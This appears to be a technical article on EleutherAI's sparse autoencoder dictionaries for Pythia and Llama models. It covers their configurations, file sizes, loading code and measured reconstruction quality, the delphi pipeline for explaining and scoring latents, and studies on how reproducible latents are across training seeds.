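The Pythia dictionaries are much smaller than the Llama 3 ones. EleutherAI's *sae-pythia-160m-32k* contains two dictionaries for each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers, one for the residual stream and one for the MLP output. It is the only one of the nine sets for which a public file listing confirms that every layer of the model is covered.

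In the model card, EleutherAI describes only half of these dictionaries, the ones for MLP outputs, which were trained on 8.2 billion tokens of the Pile in sequences of 2,049 tokens. The card for EleutherAI's *sae-pythia-70m-32k* has the same wording and also omits the residual-stream dictionaries, although that repository contains them. Li (2026) used those from layers 1 to 5 in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*.

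EleutherAI's `cfg.json` for Pythia-160M lists an expansion factor of 32 and 32,768 latents, but 32 times the model's width of 768 is only 24,576. The explicit number of latents takes precedence, and the expansion factor is a leftover default. The actual ratio of latents to model width is about 43 for Pythia-160M and 64 for Pythia-70M. In the Llama 3.1 files, the number of latents is set to zero, so the expansion factor determines the dictionary's size.

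With *k* = 16, the average latent in a Pythia-70M dictionary is active on one token in 2,048, or about once per training sequence. The average for Pythia-160M is twice that. Individual latents vary widely, since some respond to common punctuation and others to rare words. An analyst needs about 80,000 tokens of text to collect 40 examples for an average Pythia-70M latent, and about 8 million for one that is a hundred times rarer.

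One advantage of the Pythia sets over the Llama sets is that EleutherAI trained the 70M and 160M dictionaries on the Pile, the same corpus used to train the models. Llama's training data isn't public, so EleutherAI had to use RedPajama as a substitute. If Llama learned a feature from text that is rare in RedPajama, there may have been too few examples for the dictionary to learn a latent for it.

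The dictionaries cover only the three smallest of Pythia's eight sizes, though. They leave out the 6.9B model, which matches Llama 3 8B in shape and would have allowed a close comparison. EleutherAI also released no dictionaries for Pythia's intermediate checkpoints, so anyone who wants to study how a feature forms during training has to train their own first.

The last three repositories in the table have the least documentation. The pages for *sae-pythia-410m-65k* and *sae-pythia-70m-deduped-32k* list neither a dataset nor a licence. The other 70M and 160M sets and all the Llama sets have an MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Li also found no stated training budget for the deduplicated 70M set.

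The dictionaries are also harder to find than they should be. EleutherAI's *Sparse Autoencoders* collection on Hugging Face includes all five Pythia sets and later releases for Llama 3.2 1B and a distilled DeepSeek model, but omits all four sets for the 8B Llama models.

### The size of a dictionary

The file sizes are a check on the configurations and show the number format. A 32x dictionary for Llama 3 8B has about 1.07 billion weights (2 × 4,096 × 131,072), plus about 135,000 bias terms. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights take up 2.15 gigabytes, which matches the file for layer 28 in the first set. At 32 bits they take up 4.3 gigabytes, the size EleutherAI lists for layer 3 in version 2. The dictionaries in the two versions therefore have the same shape, and the version 2 files are larger only because they store each number more precisely.

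The same calculation works for Pythia. At 32 bits, a dictionary with 32,768 latents and 512 dimensions should take up 134 megabytes, which matches the files for the deduplicated 70M model. One with 65,536 latents and 1,024 dimensions should take up 537 megabytes, which matches the files for the 410M model.

Llama dictionaries for all 32 layers, at 2.15 gigabytes each, take up about 69 gigabytes, compared with 16 for Llama 3 8B itself. The 17 dictionaries in version 2 take up about 73 gigabytes. Most users will therefore want to load one layer at a time.

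### Loading a layer and reading its latents

The library downloads a single dictionary with one command. The following code loads the one for layer 10 of Llama 3 8B and finds the active latents for a short text:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer
from sae import Sae   # newer versions: from sparsify import Sae

name = "meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
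model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)

sae = Sae.load_from_hub("EleutherAI/sae-llama-3-8b-32x",
                        hookpoint="layers.10")

inputs = tokenizer("Hello, world!", return_tensors="pt")
with torch.inference_mode():
    out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)
    latents = sae.encode(out.hidden_states[11])

latents.top_indices   # which k latents are active at each token
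latents.top_acts      # how strongly
```

The output of layer 10 is at index 11 of `hidden_states` because the list begins with the token embeddings. For each token, the dictionary returns the indices and values of the *k* active latents. An analyst still has to find out what each latent responds to.

EleutherAI's example loads a whole repository with `Sae.load_many` and pairs the dictionaries with the hidden states in order. This works only if the repository has a dictionary for the embeddings and one for every layer. In version 2, the embeddings would match their dictionary, but the next dictionary, for layer 1, would receive the output of layer 0, and the mismatch would grow from there. With version 2 it is safer to pick each hidden state by number, as in the code above.

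Using the dictionaries for MLP outputs takes one more step, because `hidden_states` contains only the residual stream. Their folder names follow the names of the model's parts in PyTorch, the software framework that runs the model. For `layers.23.mlp`, a user attaches a function, called a hook, to the MLP of layer 23. Each time the model runs, PyTorch passes the MLP's output to the hook, which can pass it to the dictionary.

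A latent just below the cutoff gets a value of zero, the same as one that doesn't respond at all, so the list of active latents is less clear-cut than it looks. Li tested the effect of this on five pairs of EleutherAI's Pythia dictionaries, each pair covering two adjacent layers. Setting one active latent to zero in the first layer changed which latents were active in the second in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that became active or inactive accounted for most of the total change in latent values. An analyst comparing two similar texts should therefore be cautious about interpreting a latent that appears in only one list.

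### Measured quality

None of the model cards includes measures of how well the dictionaries work, such as reconstruction error, cross-entropy increase or the share of dead latents. For version 2 of the Llama 3 set, EleutherAI did link to a log of the training run.

Li has since measured some of the Pythia dictionaries on 512 token positions from a validation split of the Pile. The results below show variance explained, converted from Li's figures for unexplained variance.

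| Residual-stream dictionary | *k* | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 1 | 16 | 89.0% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 2 | 16 | 83.5% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 16 | 87.5% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 16 | 85.2% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 5 | 16 | 89.7% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 32 | 92.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 32 | 93.7% |
| Pythia-70M deduplicated, layer 3 | 16 | 87.4% |
| Pythia-70M deduplicated, layer 4 | 16 | 83.6% |

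The Pythia-160M dictionaries leave about half as much unexplained as the Pythia-70M ones. They also use twice as many active latents per token and are for a different model, so the table can't show which difference explains the improvement.

Li also measured Sam Marks's older ReLU dictionaries for the deduplicated 70M model. They have the same number of latents as EleutherAI's but explained about five points less of the variance, 82.6% at layer 3 and 78.3% at layer 4. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that TopK reconstructs better than ReLU, but it is weak evidence because Marks trained on 2 billion tokens, a quarter of EleutherAI's usual amount for Pythia, and the comparison doesn't control for the number of active latents.

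Li's dictionaries for the standard Pythia-70M reconstructed activations about as well as EleutherAI's, although they had half as many latents and were trained on about 200 million activations, a fortieth of EleutherAI's 8.2 billion tokens. They explained 89.1% of the variance at layer 3, slightly more than EleutherAI's, and about 84.4% at layer 4, slightly less. Li allowed 32 active latents per token instead of 16, which makes reconstruction easier. Even so, the results suggest that someone could train a similar, usable dictionary for another small model on far less data than EleutherAI used.

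Li's figures cover only nine residual-stream dictionaries. They leave out the MLP dictionaries, which are the ones EleutherAI's cards describe, and the 410M set. Variance explained is also not a substitute for the cross-entropy increase.

No reconstruction figures appear to have been published for the 8B Llama models. The closest measure of quality is from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, who scored how accurately written explanations predict when a latent is active. In their tests, dictionaries with more latents scored higher, and residual-stream dictionaries scored slightly higher than those for MLP outputs. These scores help show whether people can understand the latents, but a dictionary with easily explained latents could still miss much of the activation. A researcher who plans to edit Llama's activations through one of these dictionaries should first measure the variance explained and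 the cross-entropy increase on their own text, particularly with the unfinished checkpoints in version 2.

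## The automated explanation pipeline, July 2024 onward (delphi)

The latents in EleutherAI's dictionaries come without labels. The larger Llama 3.1 set alone has about a million latents, too many for people to go through one by one. In a blog post of 30 July 2024, EleutherAI introduced a library, first called sae-auto-interp and now delphi, that uses language models to write a short explanation of each latent and then test it.

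In October 2024, Paulo and colleagues described a more developed version of the pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Most of their experiments used Google's dictionaries for its Gemma 2 9B model rather than EleutherAI's own, so the examples below mostly come from Gemma.

### From activations to an explanation

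One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B responds to the word "buffer" and to a few words that look like it. The pipeline handles it in three steps:

1. It runs Gemma on 10 million tokens of RedPajama v2, in pieces of 256 tokens, and records where the latent is active and how strongly.
2. It picks 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent is active. It puts the active tokens between double angle brackets and lists their activation values after each passage. A language model called the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B, reads all 40 and writes a short description of what they have in common.
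3. It gives the description to a scorer, usually the same language model, along with passages that do and don't activate the latent. The better the scorer can tell them apart, the higher the score.

Ten million tokens are not enough for every latent. In a Gemma dictionary with 131,000 latents, 30% were active fewer than 200 times in the sample, and 15% were never active. This was partly because the pieces of text were short. When Paulo and colleagues used pieces of 1,024 tokens, only 5% stayed inactive. The choice of text also matters. With short pieces from the Pile, which is closer to the text Google trained the dictionaries on, only 1% stayed inactive. The 32-token passages are also too short to show a pattern that extends over several paragraphs.

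Explanations cost about $200 per million latents. Their quality doesn't depend much on the details of the prompt. Raising the number of passages from 10 to 40 increased the median fuzzing score (defined below) from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 passages gave no further gain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took longer and made little difference. Using Llama 3.1 8B as the explainer lowered the score to 0.70. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human labeller both scored 0.75, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B.

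### Top examples or the whole range

The choice of passages affects the explanation more for some latents than for others. Earlier projects often showed the explainer only the passages with the strongest activations. These tend to share a single theme, so the explanation is narrow. Weaker activations occur in more varied text, and showing the explainer these passages too means its description has to cover them as well.

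For the "buffer" latent, the explanation Llama generated from the top examples covered the concept of a buffer, as in physical barriers, chemistry or data processing. The explanation from examples across the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. This broader explanation was better, scoring 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one.

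A latent in layer 32 shows the opposite. Given its top examples, Llama described the latent as responding to text about food, often leftovers, and this explanation scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Given examples from across the whole range, Llama missed the pattern and wrote a vague explanation about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above chance.

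Sampling the whole range scored slightly higher, with a median fuzzing score of 0.76 or 0.77, depending on the sampling method, against 0.73 for top examples. However, the test favours sampling the whole range, because Paulo and colleagues drew the test passages evenly from all ten deciles of activation strength, so those explanations were tested on the kind of text they were written from. A user who only cares about strong activations may still prefer top examples.

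### Six ways to score an explanation

The older method is simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 for neurons. The scorer reads the explanation and predicts an activation $\hat{a}_t$ for every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

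Predicting a latent's activation on every token takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues argue that it is also unnecessary for most latents, because a latent is zero on nearly all tokens and most of its variation is between active and inactive. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating text, and four of their five new scores measure how well it does this.

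**Detection** tests an explanation on whole passages. The scorer receives five at a time, in random order, and marks whether each one matches the explanation. The score is the share of passages marked correctly, with activating and non-activating passages weighted equally. In the paper's main tests, each latent had 100 passages of each kind, so a score of 0.74 means 148 of 200 were marked correctly.

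In **fuzzing**, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the explanation. In activating passages, the marks are on tokens where the latent is active, and in the other passages they are on tokens where it is not.

**Surprisal** tests whether the explanation makes activating text easier to predict. For a passage $x$ and an explanation $z$, a base language model (one without training to follow instructions) gives the value

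$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is a neutral description, "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation has a higher value on activating passages than on others. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Chance is 0.5.

**Embedding** treats the explanation as a search query. A small, 400-million-parameter model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the cosine similarity between them replaces the surprisal value. The score is again an AUROC.

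**Intervention** is for latents that are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. In the July 2024 post, EleutherAI had described a latent of this kind in a Pythia model. It was active on unrelated function words and punctuation, but it raised the probability of "she", "her" and similar words. To score such a latent, the pipeline adds its direction to the model's activations while the model continues a prompt, and a second model estimates how well the explanation fits the result:

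$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)} \log p(z \mid i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)} \log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $G(x)$ is the distribution of the model's normal continuations, and $G_I(x)$ is the distribution of its continuations when the latent's direction is added. If the second model gives the explanation "words about reputation" a probability of 1 in 10,000 after a normal continuation and 1 in 100 after an altered one, that prompt contributes ln 100, or about 4.6, to the average.

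A strong enough intervention could make any latent easy to explain, for example by forcing the model to repeat one word. Intervention scores are therefore comparable only at equal strength, which Paulo and colleagues measure as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention. In layer 32 of Gemma, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. This suggests that some latents that look uninterpretable have a describable effect.

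### Costs and agreement with people

People rated how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 passages, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the active tokens). The table shows the scores' rank correlation with these ratings and the estimated cost of scoring with Llama 3.1 70B, assuming 100 test passages per latent.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with human ratings |
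|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | — | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

The lower price for simulation applies when the scorer can predict all tokens in one pass, which requires access to the model's probabilities for the prompt. Providers of the best closed models don't offer that access, so those models have to write out a prediction for each token. For one dictionary with 262,144 latents, fuzzing would cost about $1,800 and token-by-token simulation about $49,000. Fuzzing also had higher agreement with people in this comparison.

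Testing an explanation costs far more than writing one, about 30 times as much for fuzzing. The July 2024 post gives a much lower cost estimate, $1,300 to explain and score 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1, but the token counts in its cost tables cover only five test passages per latent.

The scores fall into two loose groups. Fuzzing and simulation depend on finding the right token, and their rank correlation across 800 explanations was 0.75. Detection, embedding and surprisal depend on recognising the right kind of passage, and their correlations with each other ranged from 0.62 to 0.79. Simulation and surprisal were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.15.

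An explanation can therefore pass one test and fail another. Llama explained one Gemma latent as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could see that a marked "is" was a linking verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because most English passages contain a linking verb and the explanation didn't help the scorer pick out the ones that activated this latent. The explanation of another latent, as web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which part of the address was active. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason.

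### Baselines and the Llama results

The paper reports scores for bad explanations and for a meaningless dictionary, which are needed to interpret the fuzzing score of 0.76. It also reports scores for individual neurons. All values are medians.

| Latents or neurons | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma latents with random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| TopK dictionary with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
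| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents, MLP output | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |

EleutherAI's own Llama 3.1 dictionaries have the highest scores in the paper. In the July 2024 tests, explanations for the Llama 3 8B dictionaries had scored worse than explanations for GPT-2 dictionaries, and EleutherAI suggested that the smaller expansion factor might be the reason. The Llama 3.1 dictionaries have twice the expansion factor of the Llama 3 8B ones, which is consistent with that suggestion, but they are also for a different model, and the pipeline had changed in the meantime.

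The paper gives the size of the Llama dictionaries as 65,000 latents in an appendix but as 262,000 in the table of results and the data statement. The larger number is probably correct, since it matches the repository `sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x`, and none of EleutherAI's published Llama 3 or 3.1 sets has 65,000 latents.

### The released explanations and the library

EleutherAI and Neuronpedia released bulk downloads of the explanations for five groups of dictionaries. Three groups are for Gemma 2 9B and consist of residual stream and MLP dictionaries with 16,000 latents and residual stream dictionaries with 131,000. The other two are for Llama 3.1 8B and consist of residual stream and MLP dictionaries with 262,000 latents. The release does not cover the Llama 3 8B or Pythia dictionaries, so researchers who want explanations for those have to run the pipeline.

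delphi makes this fairly simple. The README, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, has a single example command that collects activations for Pythia-160M over 10 million tokens, explains the first 100 latents at one layer with a compressed Llama 3.1 70B, and scores the explanations by detection. (The example uses a skip transcoder, a type of dictionary that EleutherAI introduced in 2025.) The language model can run locally or through a paid service. The library accepts dictionaries trained with sparsify as well as Google's for Gemma. Anyone who wants to reproduce the paper's numbers should use the separate `article_version` branch, because the main code has changed since.

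### Easy non-activating examples

The non-activating passages in these tests are mostly random text, which makes the tests easier than they look. EleutherAI's July 2024 post gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is wrong, but it would score well on detection because few random passages contain that word. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific.

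EleutherAI tested this by taking the non-activating passages from the ten most similar latents, measured by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. The scorer's accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. The drop somewhat overstates the problem, because similar latents are often active on the same text and EleutherAI did not filter out such passages. Some answers marked wrong must therefore have been correct. Still, many of the explanations evidently identified a topic or a word without the details that distinguish a latent from similar ones.

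A second test in the same post supports this. EleutherAI asked a language model to write ten passages that fit an explanation and checked whether they activated the latent. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations, the passages did not activate it, although this could be partly because the model was weak at writing them.

delphi now has an option that searches for non-activating passages with a similar meaning to the activating ones. If a user turns it on, the explainer also sees some of these passages, so that it can leave out anything the two groups share. Scores from random and similar passages are not comparable, and a published detection score should state which kind the researchers used. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for training the explainer on feedback from the latents' activations, applies the stricter standard to people. Annotators read an explanation and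 two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activates the latent, and have to pick the right one.

### Clues in the marks

Another weakness of fuzzing is the placement of the marks. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for simple rules that could pass the test without using the explanation. Neuronpedia runs an adapted version of EleutherAI's code, and most of its stored passages for GPT-2 small have the strongest activation exactly in the middle. One rule, answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, had an accuracy of 0.979 over 500 latents, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored them. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. With marks placed at random in the non-activating passages, the rule's accuracy was 0.880.

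The current version of delphi no longer centres its passages by default, but it has a similar flaw. With 32-token passages, it marks the token at index 24 in every non-activating passage but in only 4.3% of activating ones. Answering "yes" unless that token is marked gave an accuracy of 0.978. Chen also found that 10 of the 50 test passages for each latent had already been shown to the explainer, which could inflate any of the scores.

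These findings don't show that language models exploit the clues. If the models did so consistently, they would have scored higher. In the few passages where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely followed it. Their accuracy rose somewhat on latents where counting the marks would have worked, so Chen leaves open whether they count them. Detection avoids this problem because its passages have no marks, which is another reason to report it alongside fuzzing.

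### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

A more basic question is whether a high score shows that a dictionary has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with EleutherAI's own tools. They trained TopK dictionaries on the residual streams of Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with *k* = 32 and an expansion factor of 64. For each size they used several versions of the model:

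- the normal trained model;
- Pythia's checkpoint from before training;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the original token embeddings kept;
- a control, in which the trained model receives new random noise in place of each token's embedding.

Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 latents per dictionary. For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and random models overlapped, and the control's were close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

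This is compatible with the paper's random baseline, which scored only 0.55. That baseline used a random dictionary on a trained model, whereas Heap and colleagues trained their dictionaries normally on random models. A random transformer still passes on information about its input. If the same token always enters as the same vector, a dictionary can learn a latent for that token, and "the word *river*" is an easy explanation to write and to test. The control removes this consistency, and its scores are much lower.

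The dictionaries do differ in what their latents respond to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random models.

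High explanation scores therefore show that latents have patterns a language model can describe, but not that those patterns result from training. This also applies to the 0.81 and 0.83 for Llama 3.1, since the paper has no random-weight version of Llama for comparison. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that dictionaries for trained models contain more than those for random-weight models, but say average scores can't show it. They recommend routinely including a random-weight baseline, which is easy for Pythia because EleutherAI published the untrained checkpoints.

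### Judging latents without explanations

A low score is also ambiguous, because the latent may have no clear meaning or the explainer may have missed it, as with the food latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove the explanation. In their main test, intruder detection, the evaluator sees five passages, four of which activate the latent at similar strength. The evaluator has to identify the one that does not activate it, so guessing gives an accuracy of 20%.

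Paulo and Belrose applied this method to four dictionaries for the small language model SmolLM2 and did the human part themselves. Their accuracy across 56 latents averaged 65%, rising to 78% for the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. They were not neutral judges of their own dictionaries, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, which offers some reassurance.

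A variant of the test checks whether a latent means the same thing at every strength. All five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If latents were either on or off and had a single meaning, nobody could identify that passage except by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time when four passages were from the strongest decile and one was from the weakest. In the reverse case, its accuracy was about 13%, below chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents are not both binary and limited to one meaning. An explanation that ignores activation strength will therefore often be incomplete.

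They also tried a method that needs much less compute, which checks whether a small embedding model places activating passages close together. Its results were near chance except for the strongest activations, and they correlated with human intruder scores at only 0.48, probably because the embedding model represents the whole passage and gives little weight to the marked token.

Intruder detection solves the problem of bad explanations but not the other two. The intruder passages still come from unrelated text, so a scorer can succeed with only a rough idea of the latent. A single-token latent from a random transformer should also be very easy to recognise from four examples, so the method would probably not separate trained models from random ones.

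### Other ways to write explanations

Later work has also tried to improve the explanations themselves. EleutherAI's July 2024 post suggested that ordinary language might be too unreliable and sketched a formal grammar for statements such as "activates on the token *pizza* in the context of *crust*". *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) developed a full language of this kind. Its basic elements are symbols, which match an exact string; lexemes, which match all forms of a word; and fields, which match a category such as colours. Users can combine elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make parts optional or restrict them to a context. The latent in EleutherAI's example would become `@{:context crust:}([:symbol pizza:])`.

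On dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, these expressions scored about as well on detection and fuzzing as explanations written with a version of EleutherAI's prompt. The expressions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the explanations. The main advantage of the expressions is consistency, since two latents with the same function are more likely to get the same description. Software can also search and compare the expressions. But they are less exact than they look, because a language model still has to decide what belongs to a field like "colour".

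Other researchers let an AI agent test and revise explanations. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, the agent starts from a normal explanation, writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 that should not, and checks them on the model. It then revises the explanation and repeats the process. Seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and surprisal, determine which version is best. A revised explanation came first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

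These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agent could produce up to four revisions for each original explanation. With four revisions, one of them would rank first 80% of the time even if all five explanations were equally good. The individual cases are more convincing. For one latent, the original explanation described expressions of knowledge about technology, while the agent found that the latent responded to informal French.

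*Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports no gain from using an agent, which scored 82% compared with 84% for plain delphi. Human experts who could test prompts and change activations scored 58%. The post suggests that scores may be limited by the quality of the latents rather than by the explanations. Paulo and colleagues' results fit this idea, since Llama 3.1 70B, Claude and a human labeller all scored about the same on Gemma, while larger dictionaries scored higher. But the experts' low score could also mean that the tests reward a particular style of explanation. EleutherAI raised this possibility in July 2024, noting that people don't always write explanations with fuzzing and detection in mind.

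## Studies that used the dictionaries and the library, late 2024 to 2026

In January 2025, EleutherAI used its own library to test whether a second training run would find the same latents, which explanation scores can't show. A dictionary starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If training uncovers the features that a model really uses, the seed should make little difference. The result affects how far anyone can rely on a single released dictionary.

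### Two dictionaries that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. Both dictionaries had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 7 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. A simple way to compare them is to pair each latent with its nearest neighbour, but then several latents can end up with the same partner. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. For the decoder vectors, that pairing is

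$$\pi_{\text{dec}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent *i* in the first dictionary and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ is that of its partner in the second. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both A1 and A2 are nearest to B1. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6, because the alternative totals only 1.0.

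Paulo and Belrose then repeated the matching with the encoder vectors. They call a latent shared if both matchings give it the same partner and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in both, and an orphan otherwise. The threshold is a choice, but the similarities fall into two clusters. Latents with the same partner in both matchings had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the rest.

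By this definition, only 42% of the latents were shared. Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour gave almost the same share, so the matching method doesn't explain the low figure. The share was 30% for dictionaries with 131,072 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

### Latents that recur and latents that don't

Paulo and Belrose added seven more seeds, for a total of nine dictionaries and 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be unique, so some latents evidently recur in nearly every run while others almost never do. The unique share fell slowly as seeds were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so training more dictionaries may never produce a complete list of latents.

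How often a latent is active explains part of the difference. The most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine dictionaries and the rarest in only one. The pattern is less clear between these extremes, where many orphans were active more often than latents found in every run.

Paulo and Belrose ran the explanation pipeline on two of the dictionaries and found an average detection score of 0.72. Latents that recurred across more seeds scored higher on average, but many orphans also had good explanations, which suggests they are not simply noise. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague explanation about characters inside longer words. A researcher with only that dictionary might have concluded that Pythia-160M has no such feature.

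### Size, sparsity and the activation function

Several training choices affected the overlap between seeds:

- More latents lowered it.
- A higher *k* also lowered it.
- Longer training raised it.
- ReLU and Gated dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity.

The last result counts against EleutherAI's decision to leave L1 out of its library, which it justified without considering stability. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of latents in GPT-2 dictionaries were shared between seeds, but those dictionaries used ReLU and had fewer latents, both of which raise the overlap. Users who want to compare individual latents across training runs have a reason to consider L1, though those who need the best reconstruction from a few latents may still prefer TopK.

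The figure for Llama 3 8B may be low because its dictionaries had more latents than others in the comparison with the same expansion factor, or because the model is much larger. MLP latents overlapped more than residual-stream latents on GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not on Pythia. EleutherAI's released Llama 3 8B dictionaries are for the residual stream, so the 30% measured on an MLP is only a rough guide to them. The 42% applies more directly to the released Pythia-160M set, which includes MLP dictionaries with the same number of latents, trained on about the same amount of the Pile.

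### Citing a single dictionary

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the model's true features. This does not invalidate findings about individual latents. If a researcher shows that a latent is active on French text and that removing it makes the model worse at French, the finding is about a direction in the model's activations, and it holds whether or not another training run learns a latent for that direction.

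Claims that a model lacks a feature are much weaker. If no latent in the dictionary responds to a concept, the model may still represent it, and a dictionary trained with another seed might have a latent for it. Claims about how many features a model has for a topic, or about how a broad feature divides into narrower ones, are weaker for the same reason. Anyone who cites a latent should at least name the repository, hookpoint and latent number, because another dictionary for the same layer may not contain it.

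Checking a second seed requires new training. Li found no public release with two seeds and so trained several. This need not take much compute for small models. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) lists two seeds for each of its TopK configurations for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, with each dictionary trained on 100 million tokens using a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. But later work on data requirements found that short training runs have a drawback for comparing seeds.

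### More data makes latents more reproducible

In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues published *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of how much training data a dictionary needs. They trained four types of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3 8B with 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Dictionaries trained on only 5 million reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, and with 25 million the difference was usually very small.

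Matching individual latents took far more data. Ghosh and colleagues used EleutherAI's method of matching encoder and decoder vectors. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million activations and 29% after 50 million. These percentages come from comparing a small run with a larger one, so they are not directly comparable with the 42% for two equally long runs.

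The result fits the seed study, where longer training also raised the overlap. Li matched the reconstruction of the released Pythia-70M dictionaries with far less data, but given this result, the latents may not be equally reproducible. Similar caution applies to the unfinished Llama 3 checkpoints in version 2, even if their reconstruction error turns out to be low.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that more data makes two dictionaries converge on the same latents, assuming that training gets close to the best possible solution and that all best solutions contain the same latents, possibly in a different order. More data doesn't guarantee either condition. If two different sets of latents reconstruct the activations equally well, the seed can still determine which set training finds.

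### Different latents in the same subspace

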